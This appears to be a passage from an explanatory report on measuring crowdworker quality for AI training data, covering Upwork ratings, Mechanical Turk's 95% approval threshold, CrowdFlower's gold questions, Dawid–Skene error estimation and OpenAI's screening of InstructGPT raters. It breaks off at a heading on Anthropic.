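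Both studies tested whether the scores predicted hiring, not whether the people hired did good work. If clients share a prejudice, or all prefer an attractive profile, a score built from their choices will reproduce the mistake and still appear accurate. A newcomer could acquire a poor score before doing any work. Pallais's workers got more useful evidence because it came from a finished job.

### One average for many skills

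A single score also combines ratings from very different jobs. In *Dynamic, Multidimensional, and Skillset-Specific Reputation Systems for Online Work* (2021), Marios Kokkodis criticises existing systems for averaging across a worker's skills and assuming that quality stays constant. Even honest ratings can then mislead a client. A translator who takes up programming keeps a five-star average from translation, and a programmer who has improved still has a score lowered by early mistakes. Earlier work by Kokkodis and Panagiotis Ipeirotis, cited by Filippas and colleagues, found that reputation scores could predict future performance better when they took account of the job category.

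Daltayanni and de Alfaro built a version of WorkerRank with a separate score for each skill, and ranked applicants by a weighted average of their scores on the skills a job required. This ranking predicted hiring better than the general score. In one example, a client looking for a WordPress developer rejected the applicant with the highest general score, 4.82. The client made offers to three others, one of whom had a general score of only 1.42 but the highest skill-based score, 4.67. The gain disappeared for some jobs, partly because many listed only one skill.

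### Reviewers at AI data vendors

AI data vendors can run into the same problems when contributors review one another's work, as they did on the Mercor project described earlier. A reviewer who scores a colleague's rubric may know that a low score could cost that person their income. An Upwork client who has paid for bad work has some reason to be annoyed, while a reviewer has lost nothing. Review scores could therefore rise as Upwork's ratings did, and the 2015 change suggests that hiding reviewers' names would not be enough to prevent it.

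A vendor could check for inflation by having reviewers score some work after telling them the scores will not affect anyone's pay, then comparing those scores with the ordinary ones. It could also pay reviewers for accuracy, but someone would need to know the right score. Paying them for each fault they find would probably make them too harsh.

Vendors that move people between projects should also be wary of a single average rating. A contributor with an excellent record in Python may be a poor judge of medical advice. Separate scores for each field would show this, but each score would rest on fewer tasks, and an experienced contributor would be a newcomer again in every new field.

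Vendors have one advantage over Upwork's clients in finding good newcomers. When a client tries an unknown worker, the public rating shows competitors how the worker did. A vendor can keep the result private and offer more work to the people who did well, so it has a reason to pay for trial tasks. Contributors benefit less, because a good record that one vendor keeps private doesn't help them get work from another.

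## Amazon Mechanical Turk: the 95% approval threshold

On Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for very small tasks, requesters could only approve work and pay for it or reject it and pay nothing, whereas Upwork's clients could give one to five stars. Mechanical Turk calculated each worker's approval rate from these approvals and rejections, and academic researchers commonly admitted only workers with a rate of at least 95%.

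Amazon opened Mechanical Turk in November 2005. According to Silberman and Irani's *Operating an Employer Reputation System* (2016), it grew out of an internal website where employees looked for duplicate entries in Amazon's product catalogue, a job that software could not do well enough. Outside requesters later posted transcription, image labelling and survey tasks, most of which paid less than 50 cents.

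Amazon permanently shut Mechanical Turk on 30 September 2026, according to its *Closure FAQs* (2026). Kauffman, who relied on the platform as a full-time job after an illness, writes in *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here* (2026) that more than 500,000 workers had once signed up. The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* (2026) reports that Amazon's notice gave no reason beyond an internal assessment. It also cites a 2023 study in which up to 46% of workers were using AI to do their tasks.

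### How the rate worked

According to Amazon's *QualificationRequirement*, a reference page for programmers, the approval rate covered every task a worker had ever submitted, so old rejections still counted. Every worker's rate stayed at 100% until they had submitted 100 tasks, because a single rejection would otherwise have changed it too much. A newcomer with ten rejections in 99 submissions therefore had a perfect rate, which fell to 90% if a requester approved the next task. To keep such workers out, requesters could also require a minimum number of approved tasks. *Quantifying and Avoiding Unfair Qualification Labour in Crowdsourcing* (2021) found three computer science papers that used a minimum of 1,000, while guides in other fields recommended 100, which was enough to ensure that the approval rate reflected a worker's actual record.

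Requesters never saw a worker's approval rate. They set a minimum, and the platform stopped everyone below it from accepting the task, so a worker who barely qualified looked the same as one with a perfect record.

Nobody seems to have derived the 95% threshold from evidence. It was a default setting on the platform, and Amazon's *Selecting eligible workers* uses it as the worked example. The psychologists who ran the first careful test of the threshold chose 95% because many researchers already used it, and they called it arbitrary.

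### The experiments that supported the threshold

Peer, Vosgerau and Acquisti published *Reputation as a sufficient condition for data quality on Amazon Mechanical Turk* in 2014. For their first experiment, they recruited 694 American workers to take a personality survey, 458 with approval rates above 95% and 236 with rates below that. About 70% of each group also got three attention checks. One asked whether they had ever had a fatal heart attack while watching television. Each of the other two was an ordinary question preceded by an instruction to give a particular answer.

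Among the high-reputation workers, 2.6% failed at least one attention check, compared with 33.9% of the low-reputation workers. On the check about a fatal heart attack, the failure rates were 0.4% and 16.4%.

High-reputation workers also answered related questions more consistently. On a scale measuring how much people enjoy thinking, their answers had a reliability of 0.95, where 1 is perfect consistency, against 0.87 for low-reputation workers. High-reputation workers also showed anchoring, a well-known effect in which an irrelevant number pulls a later estimate towards it. In this test, the irrelevant number was the last two digits of the participant's phone number, and participants estimated how many countries there are in Africa. Low-reputation workers showed the effect only if they had passed the attention checks. Among high-reputation workers, adding the checks made no difference to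 data quality.

Perhaps experienced workers recognised the checks, which researchers had been reusing for years. The second experiment therefore used new ones. One showed six people in an office and asked how many there were, but a long introduction told participants to answer seven. Peer and colleagues also wanted to compare workers who had completed more than 500 tasks with those who had completed fewer than 100, at both high and low approval rates.

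Peer and colleagues recruited 537 high-reputation workers in less than two days. In ten days they found no more than 30 workers with approval rates below 90%, even after raising the pay from 70 cents to a dollar, so they dropped the low-reputation half of the experiment. Among workers given attention checks, 80.3% of the more productive passed them all, compared with 70.9% of the less productive. The 269 more productive workers also gave more consistent answers than the 268 less productive ones on all three personality scales. The checks improved the data somewhat among less productive workers, but Peer and colleagues interpreted the results as showing no improvement among more productive ones. They concluded that researchers could rely on a high approval rate, preferably combined with a long record, and do without attention checks.

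The second experiment supports this less strongly than the first. About a quarter of the high-reputation workers who got the new checks failed at least one, up from under 3%. The new checks were harder, and one involved arithmetic, so the increase doesn't prove that workers had memorised the old ones, but it suggests the 3% understated how many workers were inattentive. The experiment also had no low-reputation group, so it couldn't show that the approval rate predicted anything. If Amazon's rule about the first 100 submissions already applied, many of the less productive workers qualified as "high reputation" automatically, and the comparison by productivity may have partly compared people with a reputation to people without one.

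Peer and colleagues offered two explanations for the shortage of low-reputation workers. Rejections might have driven bad workers out, or requesters might be approving work too readily. They thought the first was more likely, but warned that the approval rate would become less informative if the second were true.

### The 2018 crisis

Hauser, Moss and colleagues (2022) report in *Evaluating CloudResearch's Approved Group as a solution for problematic data quality* that by 2016, nearly half of the studies in leading psychology journals used data from Mechanical Turk. In 2018, researchers began to find large numbers of nonsensical written answers, and respondents who agreed with both a statement and its opposite. Many of the bad responses came from a handful of locations, so researchers suspected bots, but later investigations pointed to people outside the United States who had disguised their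 location to enter surveys meant for Americans. An approval rate does not indicate a worker's location, and the usual 95% threshold had not kept these respondents out.

*A panel for lemons?* (Matherly, 2019) examined approval ratings through surveys and experiments with 1,875 workers in five studies. Requesters judged work too favourably (positivity bias), so approval rates failed to distinguish between workers except at the very top of the scale. This resembles the reputation inflation on Upwork, although Matherly found a bias in the ratings, not a rise over time. Matherly recommended raising the threshold from 95% to 99%. The tasks in the studies were largely subjective, which may have hidden some differences in quality, and the participants were people who choose research tasks.

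Hauser and colleagues tested CloudResearch's lists of vetted workers as an alternative to the threshold. CloudResearch, which helps academics run studies on Mechanical Turk, had put roughly 100,000 workers on an Approved list and 65,000 on a Blocked list. It based the lists on its own test surveys, technical checks for disguised locations and repeat entries, and researchers' private lists of workers they did not want back. A researcher could add someone to a private list without rejecting their work, so the worker kept both the pay and the approval rate.

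The study recruited about 300 people from each list and another 300 through the usual requirements of at least a 95% approval rate and 100 approved tasks. This third group, the Standard sample, could include people from either list and people CloudResearch had never vetted.

| Measure | Approved | Standard | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading questions answered correctly, out of 6 | 5.25 | 4.61 | 3.57 |
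| Attention checks passed, out of 4 | 3.87 | 3.42 | 3.02 |
| Willing to pay more than $20 for a soda | 3.0% | 18.8% | 35.8% |
| Sensible answer to whether the moon ever needs a haircut | 97.7% | 91.6% | 83.6% |
| Left the survey window during quiz questions | 18.3% | 28.9% | 33.2% |

One participant offered $780,000 for the soda. Poor answers also weakened the results of the psychology experiments in the survey. People are usually more willing to save five lives by pulling a lever that kills one person than by pushing that person in front of a train. This difference in willingness was 62 percentage points in the Approved group, 43 in the Standard sample and 21 in the Blocked group. The anchoring effect disappeared among Blocked workers.

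Five of the study's six authors were employees of CloudResearch, which sells access to the Approved list. The authors registered their plan in advance and published their data, which limits selective reporting. But CloudResearch had built the lists partly by testing workers' attention and comprehension, so the Approved group was likely to do better on more tests of that kind. The study provides less evidence about whether the list identifies people who do other work well.

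The evidence that standards had fallen since 2014 is also mixed. Hauser and colleagues report that 72% of the Standard sample passed every attention check, compared with 80% to 90% in the earlier experiments. However, only 71% of the less productive workers had passed every check in Peer's second experiment, and the two studies used different checks. The stronger evidence is that only about 60% of the Standard sample could correctly describe three simple pictures, even though everyone in the sample had met the threshold.

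A higher threshold would have left few people to recruit. Hauser and colleagues had planned a fourth group of workers with approval rates of at least 99% and at least 1,000 approved tasks, but found that fewer than 3,500 workers on the platform qualified.

### What lenient requesters do to the rate

Suppose that 30% of a worker's output is bad and requesters reject one bad piece in ten. They reject 3% of everything the worker submits, and the worker's approval rate is 97%, comfortably above the threshold. More generally,

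approval rate = 1 − b × d − (1 − b) × w

where b is the share of the worker's output that is bad, d is the chance that a requester rejects a bad piece, and w is the chance that a requester wrongly rejects a good one. If d is 10% and w is zero, half of a worker's output can be bad before the rate drops below 95%.

Real requesters were more lenient still. Hauser and colleagues cite data showing that researchers rejected just 0.5% of 40 million submissions through CloudResearch. The usual estimate is that 8% to 12% of survey responses are poor. If 10% of the submissions were bad and every rejection was deserved, researchers rejected one in twenty bad submissions. At that rate, someone who submitted only rubbish would still have an approval rate of about 95%. Researchers probably rejected blatant rubbish more often than ordinary carelessness, so that person's real rate would be lower, but most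 bad work is less blatant.

A worker's approval rating fell below 95% only if requesters rejected more than 5% of the worker's submissions overall. Edelman, Moss and Rosenzweig report that only 4% of researchers using CloudResearch ever rejected more than 5% of submissions, and 49% had never rejected any.

Researchers had good reasons for rarely rejecting work. Many university ethics boards forbid them to withhold payment from participants. Checking takes time, there is no agreed standard for bad survey data, and a researcher might punish someone who had tried. The platform also approved unreviewed work automatically within 30 days. Amazon's *Approving and rejecting work* recommends rejecting only work that shows no effort, and calls it inappropriate to penalise workers for misunderstanding an instruction. A requester who followed this advice would approve careful but wrong answers, so even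 if every requester had followed it, the approval rate would have measured effort better than accuracy.

Researchers who approved bad work saved time and avoided an argument, but they left the problem to whoever recruited that worker next. Upwork clients who gave generous ratings were in much the same position. CloudResearch's private exclusion lists avoided part of the problem because researchers could record a bad experience without withholding the worker's pay.

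### Rejection from the worker's side

Some researchers were lenient, but other requesters rejected good work. In *Taking a HIT*, McInnis, Cosley and colleagues (2016) analysed 1,092 comments by 391 American workers about the platform's terms and found that 437 were about rejection. Workers accepted that some rejections were fair, but complained about broken forms, unclear instructions and requesters who never replied. One worker lost a payment for skipping the translation part of a survey, but said the survey had no such part.

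The platform required requesters to explain each rejection but accepted any text, so some typed "X" or a full stop. Software could also reject work without anyone looking at it. Silberman and Irani describe a common arrangement in which two workers label the same photo and a third breaks any tie. The program pays the two who agree and rejects the other's work. If the photo is ambiguous, or the outvoted worker noticed something the others missed, a reasonable answer lowers that worker's approval rate. The same rule would be worse for preference labels, where honest raters often disagree.

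Workers got no pay for rejected work, yet the requester could keep and use it. Amazon's *Participation Agreement* prohibited rejection without good cause, but it also transferred ownership of the work as soon as the worker performed it and stated that Amazon would not resolve disputes. A worker could write to the requester, who did not have to answer.

In 2008 Silberman and Irani responded to these complaints by building Turkopticon, a website and browser extension where workers rate requesters on pay, speed of payment, fairness and communication. By January 2016 it had 290,000 reviews of 42,000 requesters. In an experiment by three economists, which Silberman and Irani cite, effective wages were about 40% higher with well-rated requesters than with neutral or badly rated ones, and well-rated requesters attracted workers nearly twice as fast. But a requester with bad reviews could start again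 under a new name, and only about 1,000 workers posted reviews in an average month.

Even a requester's good record could mislead. In August 2022 a requester called AI Insights, with an approval figure of 99%, posted more than 75,000 simple tasks and then rejected all the submissions, according to Turkopticon's *Open Letter to Amazon Mturk*. Its approval figure fell to 5% the next day. Turkopticon's *Newsletter 22* (2022) notes that tasks of one or two clicks had looked like a good way for newer workers to raise their approval rates. More than 40 days later, some workers found that their rejections had disappeared without explanation. In a survey reported in Turkopticon's *Amazon, we need some answers*, only four of the 35 affected workers who replied had any rejections reversed, covering 121 of the group's 3,639 submissions. Some workers were left with approval rates too low to qualify for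 any work.

A worker with 1,000 approvals and no rejections who had 100 tasks rejected in such a batch would drop to 91%. Getting back to 95% would then take 900 approvals in a row, all on tasks still open to people below the threshold. Turkopticon's *End the Harm of Mass Rejections*, a petition to Amazon, proposed that when a requester rejected everything, only ten rejections a day should affect a worker's rate. Under that rule, the same worker would have dropped only to 99% if the batch had taken a single day.

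### Why workers chose easy tasks

A worker close to the 95% threshold needs 19 approvals to offset each rejection, and the easiest approvals come from short tasks with obvious answers. A long task with vague instructions might pay better, but the work is more likely to be rejected, and a rejection wastes more of the worker's time. McInnis and colleagues found that workers responded by choosing short, simple, clearly defined tasks and avoiding requesters they didn't know.

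According to Amazon's *FAQs*, a Mechanical Turk worker who accepted a task could return it unfinished without affecting their rating. This was sensible because it gave people who could not do a task a reason to admit it, but it also let workers choose which tasks counted toward their rating.

A careful worker who takes on ambiguous tasks might do only 2% of them badly. If requesters reject a tenth of her bad work and, because they misjudge difficult answers, 6% of her good work, her approval rate is about 94%. The careless worker from the earlier example, who does 30% of his easy tasks badly but has no good work rejected, has a 97% approval rate. A 95% threshold therefore excludes the careful worker and admits the careless one, even to difficult tasks he has never tried.

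The approval threshold matters for AI training data because the most useful tasks are often hard. A contributor comparing two long legal answers must spend time on details that a reviewer may not notice. If she could lose future work over an unexplained rejection, she would do better to choose the answer most reviewers would choose, or to avoid the task. Either choice would raise her approval rate, but the developer would learn less from her.

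A high approval rate doesn't show that a worker is honest about things a requester can't check. In *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP* (2023), workers reported frequently lying on demographic questions. A false age or occupation would rarely lead to a rejection. A worker can also have a high rate because they bought the account.

### What a useful threshold would require

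An approval threshold is good evidence of quality only if requesters reject bad work often enough for bad workers to fall below it. If requesters never reject good work, a worker whose output is 30% bad falls below a 95% threshold only if requesters reject more than one in six of the bad pieces. If 10% of the output is bad, requesters must reject more than half of the bad pieces.

The rejections also have to be accurate. Telling reviewers to be stricter could make the approval rate less useful if they mostly rejected unusual answers. A data vendor could measure reviewers' accuracy by having a second reviewer judge a random sample of both accepted and rejected work without knowing the first decision. For preference labels, the two reviewers might agree and still be wrong about what the developer wanted.

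Finally, the rate must not depend on which tasks the worker chose. A vendor can assign tasks at random within a field, or compare contributors only on shared tasks, as Topcoder does. It would also have to count abandoned tasks, because otherwise contributors would hand back the hard ones, but it should not treat every abandoned task as a failure.

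## CrowdFlower: test questions with known answers

An approval rate on Mechanical Turk reflected how strict requesters were as well as how good the worker was. CrowdFlower, a San Francisco company that ran jobs for clients on Mechanical Turk and other platforms, measured workers more directly. It hid questions with known answers, called gold questions, among the ordinary tasks and counted how many each worker got right.

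Lukas Biewald and Chris Van Pelt founded CrowdFlower, which became Figure Eight in April 2018, according to FinTech Futures' *Figure Eight acquired by Appen*. Appen, a data vendor, bought the company in 2019 and says workers made 325 million judgements through it in 2018. Appen still offers a version of the system and calls the gold questions "test questions".

### From entry quiz to removal

The client who owns a job picks some items from the data as test questions and enters the right answer to each, with a short reason. Anyone who wants to do the job first takes a quiz made up entirely of these questions. According to Appen's *Test Question Enabling and Quiz Mode*, people who fail get no pay and can never work on that job.

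Those who pass move on to pages of ordinary items, with one test question per page by default. Appen's *Guide To: Test Question Settings* explains that the client sets a single minimum accuracy for both stages. A worker who falls below it at any time loses access to the job, and the system disregards all their answers. It then collects replacement answers from workers who are still above the minimum, according to Appen's *Quality Management*.

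Test questions also help train workers, because a worker who gets one wrong normally sees the right answer and the client's reason for it. This is useful because many people read the instructions only after making a mistake. But the feedback also reveals which question was the test. Appen's *Guide to: Test Questions in Quality Flow* describes a setting that hides the answer so that workers don't know they have been tested, but then they don't learn from the mistake.

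Sometimes the client's answer to a test question is wrong. Workers can contest a question, and Appen automatically pauses the job if too many people miss and contest its questions. If the client corrects or disables a question, the system recalculates everyone's score and readmits the workers it had removed because of that question.

### What ten questions can tell

Suppose a quiz has ten questions and a pass mark of eight. If a worker has the same chance p of getting each question right, and the questions are independent, the chance of passing a quiz of n questions with a pass mark of m is

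P(pass) = Σ C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k), summed from k = m to k = n

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k questions the worker gets right. The table compares this quiz with one twice as long and one with a higher pass mark.

| Worker's true accuracy | 8 of 10 | 16 of 20 | 9 of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 93.0% | 95.7% | 73.6% |
| 70% | 38.3% | 23.8% | 14.9% |
| 60% | 16.7% | 5.1% | 4.6% |
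| 50% (a coin-flipper on yes/no questions) | 5.5% | 0.6% | 1.1% |

The ten-question quiz turns away 7% of workers who are right 90% of the time and admits 17% of those who are right 60% of the time. Doubling its length reduces these error rates to about 4% and 5%. Raising the pass mark to nine keeps out weak workers as well as the longer quiz does, but turns away more than a quarter of the good ones.

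How many weak workers end up on the job depends on who applies. If 100 people with 90% accuracy and 100 with 60% accuracy take the ten-question quiz, about 93 of the first group and 17 of the second pass. If a well-paid job attracts 1,000 of the weaker workers instead, about 167 of them pass, more than the 93 good ones. About 51 of the 1,000 would pass the longer quiz. These figures also assume that each person takes the quiz only once, but people who can open a new account can retake it.

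The test questions that follow the quiz soon catch most of the weak workers who passed it. If the minimum accuracy is 80%, a worker who is right 60% of the time will usually fall below it within a dozen more test questions.

The same rule is also hard on good workers. Suppose the quiz answers count towards the running score. A worker who passed with eight out of ten and misses the next test question drops to 8 out of 11, or 73%, and loses all the work they have done. They would have needed four right answers in a row first for a mistake to leave them at 80%. On a long enough job, about 15% of the workers who are right 90% of the time and passed the quiz would fall below 80%, most of them early on, when each answer moves the score more. Counting those who failed the quiz, the system would reject roughly one good worker in five. A client could avoid much of this by setting the bar for removal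 lower than the pass mark, or by waiting for more answers before removing anyone.

Even a long record leaves a wide margin of error in estimating a worker's accuracy. Someone who answers 80 of 100 test questions correctly could plausibly have a true accuracy between 71% and 87%.

### When most of the answers are the same

A longer quiz does little to screen out workers who can pass without judging each question. If 80% of the right answers are "no", a worker who always answers "no" passes the ten-question quiz 68% of the time and the twenty-question quiz 63% of the time.

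The computer scientist Panos Ipeirotis met this problem when he hired workers to sort websites by how suitable they were for children. One worker marked almost every site as fit for a general audience, including 99% of the pornographic ones. Ipeirotis (2011) simplifies the example in *Crowdsourcing using Mechanical Turk* by supposing that 85% of sites are suitable for everyone and the rest are pornographic. A worker who marks every site as suitable without looking at it is then wrong 15% of the time, while a conscientious worker who gets 80% of each kind right is wrong 20% of the time. Any minimum accuracy between 80% and 85% would accept the first worker and reject the second.

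An obvious remedy is to use a more even mix of answers in the test questions than in the real data, but workers also learn from these questions, and an unrepresentative mix might teach them the wrong expectations. Le, Edmonds and colleagues (2010), in *Ensuring quality in crowdsourced search relevance evaluation*, tested this at CrowdFlower with data from a large online retailer. Workers saw a search query and a product, and labelled the product "Matching", "Not Matching", "Off Topic" or "Spam". An iPhone case, for example, did not match a search for "iphone". In the data used to measure accuracy, 82.67% of the right answers were "Not Matching".

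Le and colleagues randomly assigned workers to five versions of the job that differed only in their training questions. The answer was "Not Matching" for 8%, 23%, 47%, 56% or 84% of these questions, depending on the version. Each worker first had to complete 20 training items, with feedback on mistakes, and then got five more for every 20 items of ordinary work. Of the 255 people who came to the job, 149 did the training and 116 passed.

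The average worker's accuracy rose steadily with the share of "Not Matching" answers in the training questions, from 69% in the first version to 79% in the last, whose mix was closest to the real data. By this measure, training on a realistic mix was best. However, a worker who always answered "Not Matching" would have scored 82.67%, higher than the average in any version.

Individual workers were less accurate in the 47% version, where "Matching" and "Not Matching" were about equally common, but the version did better when Le and colleagues took a majority vote on each item. The vote was right 87.67% of the time, compared with 85% in the 84% version. This is probably because workers who had learned to expect "Not Matching" tended to miss the same matching products, and a majority vote can't correct a mistake that most of the workers make.

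This experiment is too small to be a strong basis for a rule. Le and colleagues ran each version once, with between 17 and 37 workers who passed the training. The published percentages fit a test set of 600 items, which would make the gap between the two votes just 16 items. Some workers may also have done earlier runs of the job, in which about 80% of the answers were "Matching".

Even so, Appen's *Test Question Best Practices* similarly recommends roughly equal numbers of "yes" and "no" answers. A client who follows this advice should not treat the score as an estimate of accuracy on the real work. A worker who recognises 80% of matches and 95% of non-matches would score 87.5% on the balanced test questions, but about 92% on data like the retailer's.

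### Keeping the questions secret

Gold questions lose their value once workers can recognise them, because good answers to those questions no longer indicate the quality of the rest of the work. Clients can use larger sets of questions, replace them regularly and disguise them better, all of which costs money.

Appen recommends 50 to 100 test questions per job, indistinguishable from the ordinary data. It shows each question to a worker only once, which limits how much one person can do. If a job has 100 questions, with ten in the quiz and one on every page of ten items, a worker runs out of them after 810 ordinary items unless the client lets them continue untested. The test questions also take up a tenth of those pages without producing new data. Appen's *Guide to: Test Question Creation Interface* advises against reusing questions in other jobs, because long-term workers may learn the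 answers, so the client has to write new ones for each job.

In the image-labelling project for *Un-Doubling Diffusion* (2025), annotators had to score at least 85% on an entry exam, and each task they then received had a 10% chance of being a gold question. The researchers prepared about 2,000 gold images, each of which needed a correct answer in advance, and limited each person to 200 tasks a day. An annotator who reached that limit would see about 20 gold images a day, so the set could last them 100 days without a repeat.

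Preparing gold questions is feasible for pictures. But if an expert needed half an hour to settle the right answer to a legal question, 100 gold questions would take 50 hours. With preference labels, experts may also disagree about which response is better.

Badly designed gold questions can lead researchers to the wrong conclusion. In *Ensuring Reliable Participation in Subjective Video Quality Tests Across Platforms* (2025), people on Mechanical Turk compared compressed videos with the originals, on a scale where zero meant no difference. With the first gold questions, lightly compressed videos scored −1.92, which suggested that viewers could easily see the damage. The researchers then redesigned the gold questions and used them to reject 38.8% of submissions. The same level of compression now scored −0.09, in line with the theoretical expectation that nobody can see it. To check the new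 set, the researchers hid a second group of gold questions that they didn't use for screening, and participants whose work they had accepted passed these 97.5% of the time.

Software can reduce the cost of writing gold questions. *Programmatic Gold* (Oleson et al., 2011) describes how CrowdFlower did this. A program takes records with known answers and plants particular kinds of error in them, chosen to match the mistakes workers often make. For example, if a record correctly links a restaurant to its website, the program could swap in the website of a different restaurant with a similar name, which changes the right answer from "match" to "no match". Because the planted error is known, the program can also tell a worker who misses it exactly what to look for.

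A data vendor could similarly plant a wrong deadline in a good legal answer and see which contributors notice. This would test whether they catch errors that somebody had thought of in advance, but it would show much less about whether they can spot a weak argument.

Another approach is to mark gold questions openly and use them only for teaching. *The challenge of variable effort crowdsourcing and how visible gold can help* describes a job in which workers drew boxes around objects in images, some of which contained many more objects than others. Showing workers visible gold questions, and refining how the questions were presented, improved the accuracy of the boxes by 7%. A client who uses this approach needs another way to identify careless workers.

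### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

Comparing workers' answers to the same items can help estimate how accurate each worker is even if nobody knows the right answers, because someone who often disagrees with everyone else is probably making mistakes. Dawid and Skene (1979) turned this idea into a statistical method in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*. They had medical records in mind, where several doctors may take the same patient's history and write down different things.

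If we knew the right answers, we could work out each worker's accuracy, and if we knew each worker's accuracy, we could make a good guess at the right answers. Since we know neither at first, Dawid and Skene start with a rough guess and alternate between the two steps. Toloka's *DawidSkene*, the documentation for a free software version, calls them by their usual names, the E-step and the M-step. The E-step estimates how likely each possible answer is, given the workers' error rates, and the M-step estimates the error rates, given those probabilities.

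Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla each decide whether the two product listings in each of 100 pairs are for the same product. All three agree on 61 pairs. The other two outvote Ana on 7, Ben on 16 and Carla on 16. For simplicity, assume that "same" and "different" are equally common and that each worker is equally accurate on both.

We begin by treating the majority answer as correct. Ana agrees with it on 93 pairs, and Ben and Carla on 84 each, so the first estimates of their accuracy are 93%, 84% and 84%.

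Next, we use those estimates to reconsider the answers. On the seven pairs where Ana is outvoted, either she is right and the other two are wrong, or the reverse. The odds that she is right are

(0.93 / 0.07) × (0.16 / 0.84)² ≈ 0.48

or a probability of about 33%. The majority is still the better bet, but it is no longer certain.

We then recalculate everyone's accuracy. For each of those seven pairs, Ana gets a third of a point, and Ben and Carla get two-thirds each. We score the other pairs the same way, using their own probabilities. Ben and Carla drop to about 82%, while Ana stays near 93%. These new figures raise the probability that Ana is right when she is outvoted to 40%. It passes 50% after about eight rounds and settles at 54%, with Ana's accuracy at 95% and the others' at 80%. Dawid and Skene call the algorithm "slow but sure". It ends up rating Ana's answer as slightly more likely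 to be right than the one Ben and Carla both gave, without using any known answers.

The full method estimates a separate error rate for each kind of mistake. *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (Passonneau and Carpenter, 2014) gives an example in which 20% of items belong to category 1 and 80% to category 2. Two annotators choose category 1 for an item and a third chooses category 2. The first two mistake category 2 for category 1 40% and 30% of the time, while the third is more accurate. Multiplying each category's frequency by the probability of getting those three answers gives 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.1 = 0.00975 for category 1 and 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.0768 for category 2. Category 2 therefore has a probability of 89%, even though two of the three annotators chose category 1.

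Separate error rates also make it possible to use people who are consistently biased. Ipeirotis found that the chief executive of AdSafe, the company that needed the website labels, usually rated sites one level stricter than they deserved. He was wrong 73% of the time, far more often than the worker who called everything suitable. But whenever he chose "parental guidance", the site was suitable for everyone, so a program could correct his label. The careless worker's answers were useless because they were the same for every kind of site.

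This is a good argument against removing everyone below a fixed accuracy. Ipeirotis adds that a threshold gives good workers no reason to do better than the minimum and excludes mediocre but useful workers. He would instead pay people according to the estimated quality of their work.

Passonneau and Carpenter tried the method on a real job, in which workers chose the meaning of a word in a sentence. Up to 25 people labelled each sentence. Their labels cost less than half as much as those from trained annotators, and for most sentences the model assigned a high probability to one meaning, even for words on which trained annotators had often disagreed.

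### When workers make the same mistakes

The method depends on an assumption that *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) sets out as a formula. For Ana, Ben and Carla, it is

P(a, b, c | truth) = P(a | truth) × P(b | truth) × P(c | truth)

where a, b and c are their answers. Once we know the right answer to an item, learning that Ben got it wrong must tell us nothing about whether Carla did. *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) points out a second assumption, that each worker's behaviour stays constant.

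Suppose instead that Ben and Carla learned the same mistaken rule and always give the same answer. They are still right on 80 pairs out of 100, and Ana is still right on 95. If her mistakes are unrelated to theirs, all three will agree on about 77 pairs and Ana will be outvoted on the other 23, even though she will be right on 19 of them. Because Ben and Carla always agree and Ana often differs from them, the method estimates their accuracy at 100% and hers at 77%. More rounds don't correct this, and a client who acted on the scores would remove the most accurate worker.

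Torrance (1994) found the same pattern in a thesis on evaluating medical tests. When some observers' errors depend on one another, the method usually underestimates their error rates and overestimates those of any independent observers in the group.

Language models provide an extreme case. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven companies label 1,000 pairs of sentences according to whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer, and calculated how many independent judges the nine were worth with a formula from survey statistics:

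effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, the result is about 2.2. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same quality would almost never all be wrong. The Dawid–Skene method scored 70.7%, slightly below the 72.0% of a simple majority vote. On another dataset it did slightly better than the vote, but it never came close to making up for the judges' lack of independence.

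The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may share fewer mistakes. The result still matters for a vendor that judges contributors by whether they agree with each other, because contributors who consult similar models will probably copy similar errors. The vendor would then count those matching errors as evidence of skill.

A few gold questions can reveal errors that agreement between workers hides. On 20 of them, Ana would miss one on average, while Ben and Carla would both miss the same four. Ipeirotis's software accepts trusted labels alongside the workers' own, so a client can use gold questions and agreement together. The trusted labels must come from someone whose answers the client has good reason to trust more than Ben and Carla's.

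## OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta: choosing the people who rate model responses

Developers that test candidates on preference labels often use their own staff's choices as the trusted answers. The developers that have published their selection procedures differed widely in how much weight they gave to agreement with staff.

### OpenAI: agreement with the researchers

OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a version of its GPT-3 language model and a forerunner of ChatGPT, to follow instructions. As Ouyang, Wu and colleagues explain in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the company hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI to write demonstrations and rank responses. OpenAI wanted people who could spot harmful content and were sensitive to the preferences of different demographic groups.

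Candidates took a screening test in which they flagged sensitive text, ranked model responses and wrote their own responses to sensitive prompts. They also rated their own ability to recognise text that would offend particular groups. The researchers compared the flags and rankings with their own and graded the written responses out of seven. They looked for at least 75% agreement and a grade of six, but did not apply either cut-off strictly.

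OpenAI also hired a second group from the same vendors that took no screening test and produced no training data. The screened contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, compared with 77.3% for the unscreened group, a gap larger than the margins of error. The two groups may have judged different responses, so the gap doesn't show that the test lowered agreement. But screening for agreement with the researchers evidently did not select contractors who were unusually likely to agree with one another.

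The choice of individuals also seems to have made little difference to the reward model. Ouyang and colleagues split their contractors into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time and tested them on the fifth. The models correctly predicted the choices of contractors in the training groups 72.4% of the time, compared with 69.6% for the fifth group. However, all the contractors had passed the same test and followed the same instructions, so the experiment could not show how a very different group would have affected the model.

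Contractors ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, and the training program turned each ranking into pairs. Nine responses make 36 pairs, and a contractor who misread the prompt and ranked the best response last would mislabel eight of them. Ouyang and colleagues found that pairs from the same ranking were closely related, so such a dataset contains far more labels than independent judgements. When they shuffled the pairs together as separate judgements, the reward model learned the training examples too closely and did worse on new ones. They fixed this by training on all the pairs from a ranking together.

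### Anthropic: the quality of the conversation

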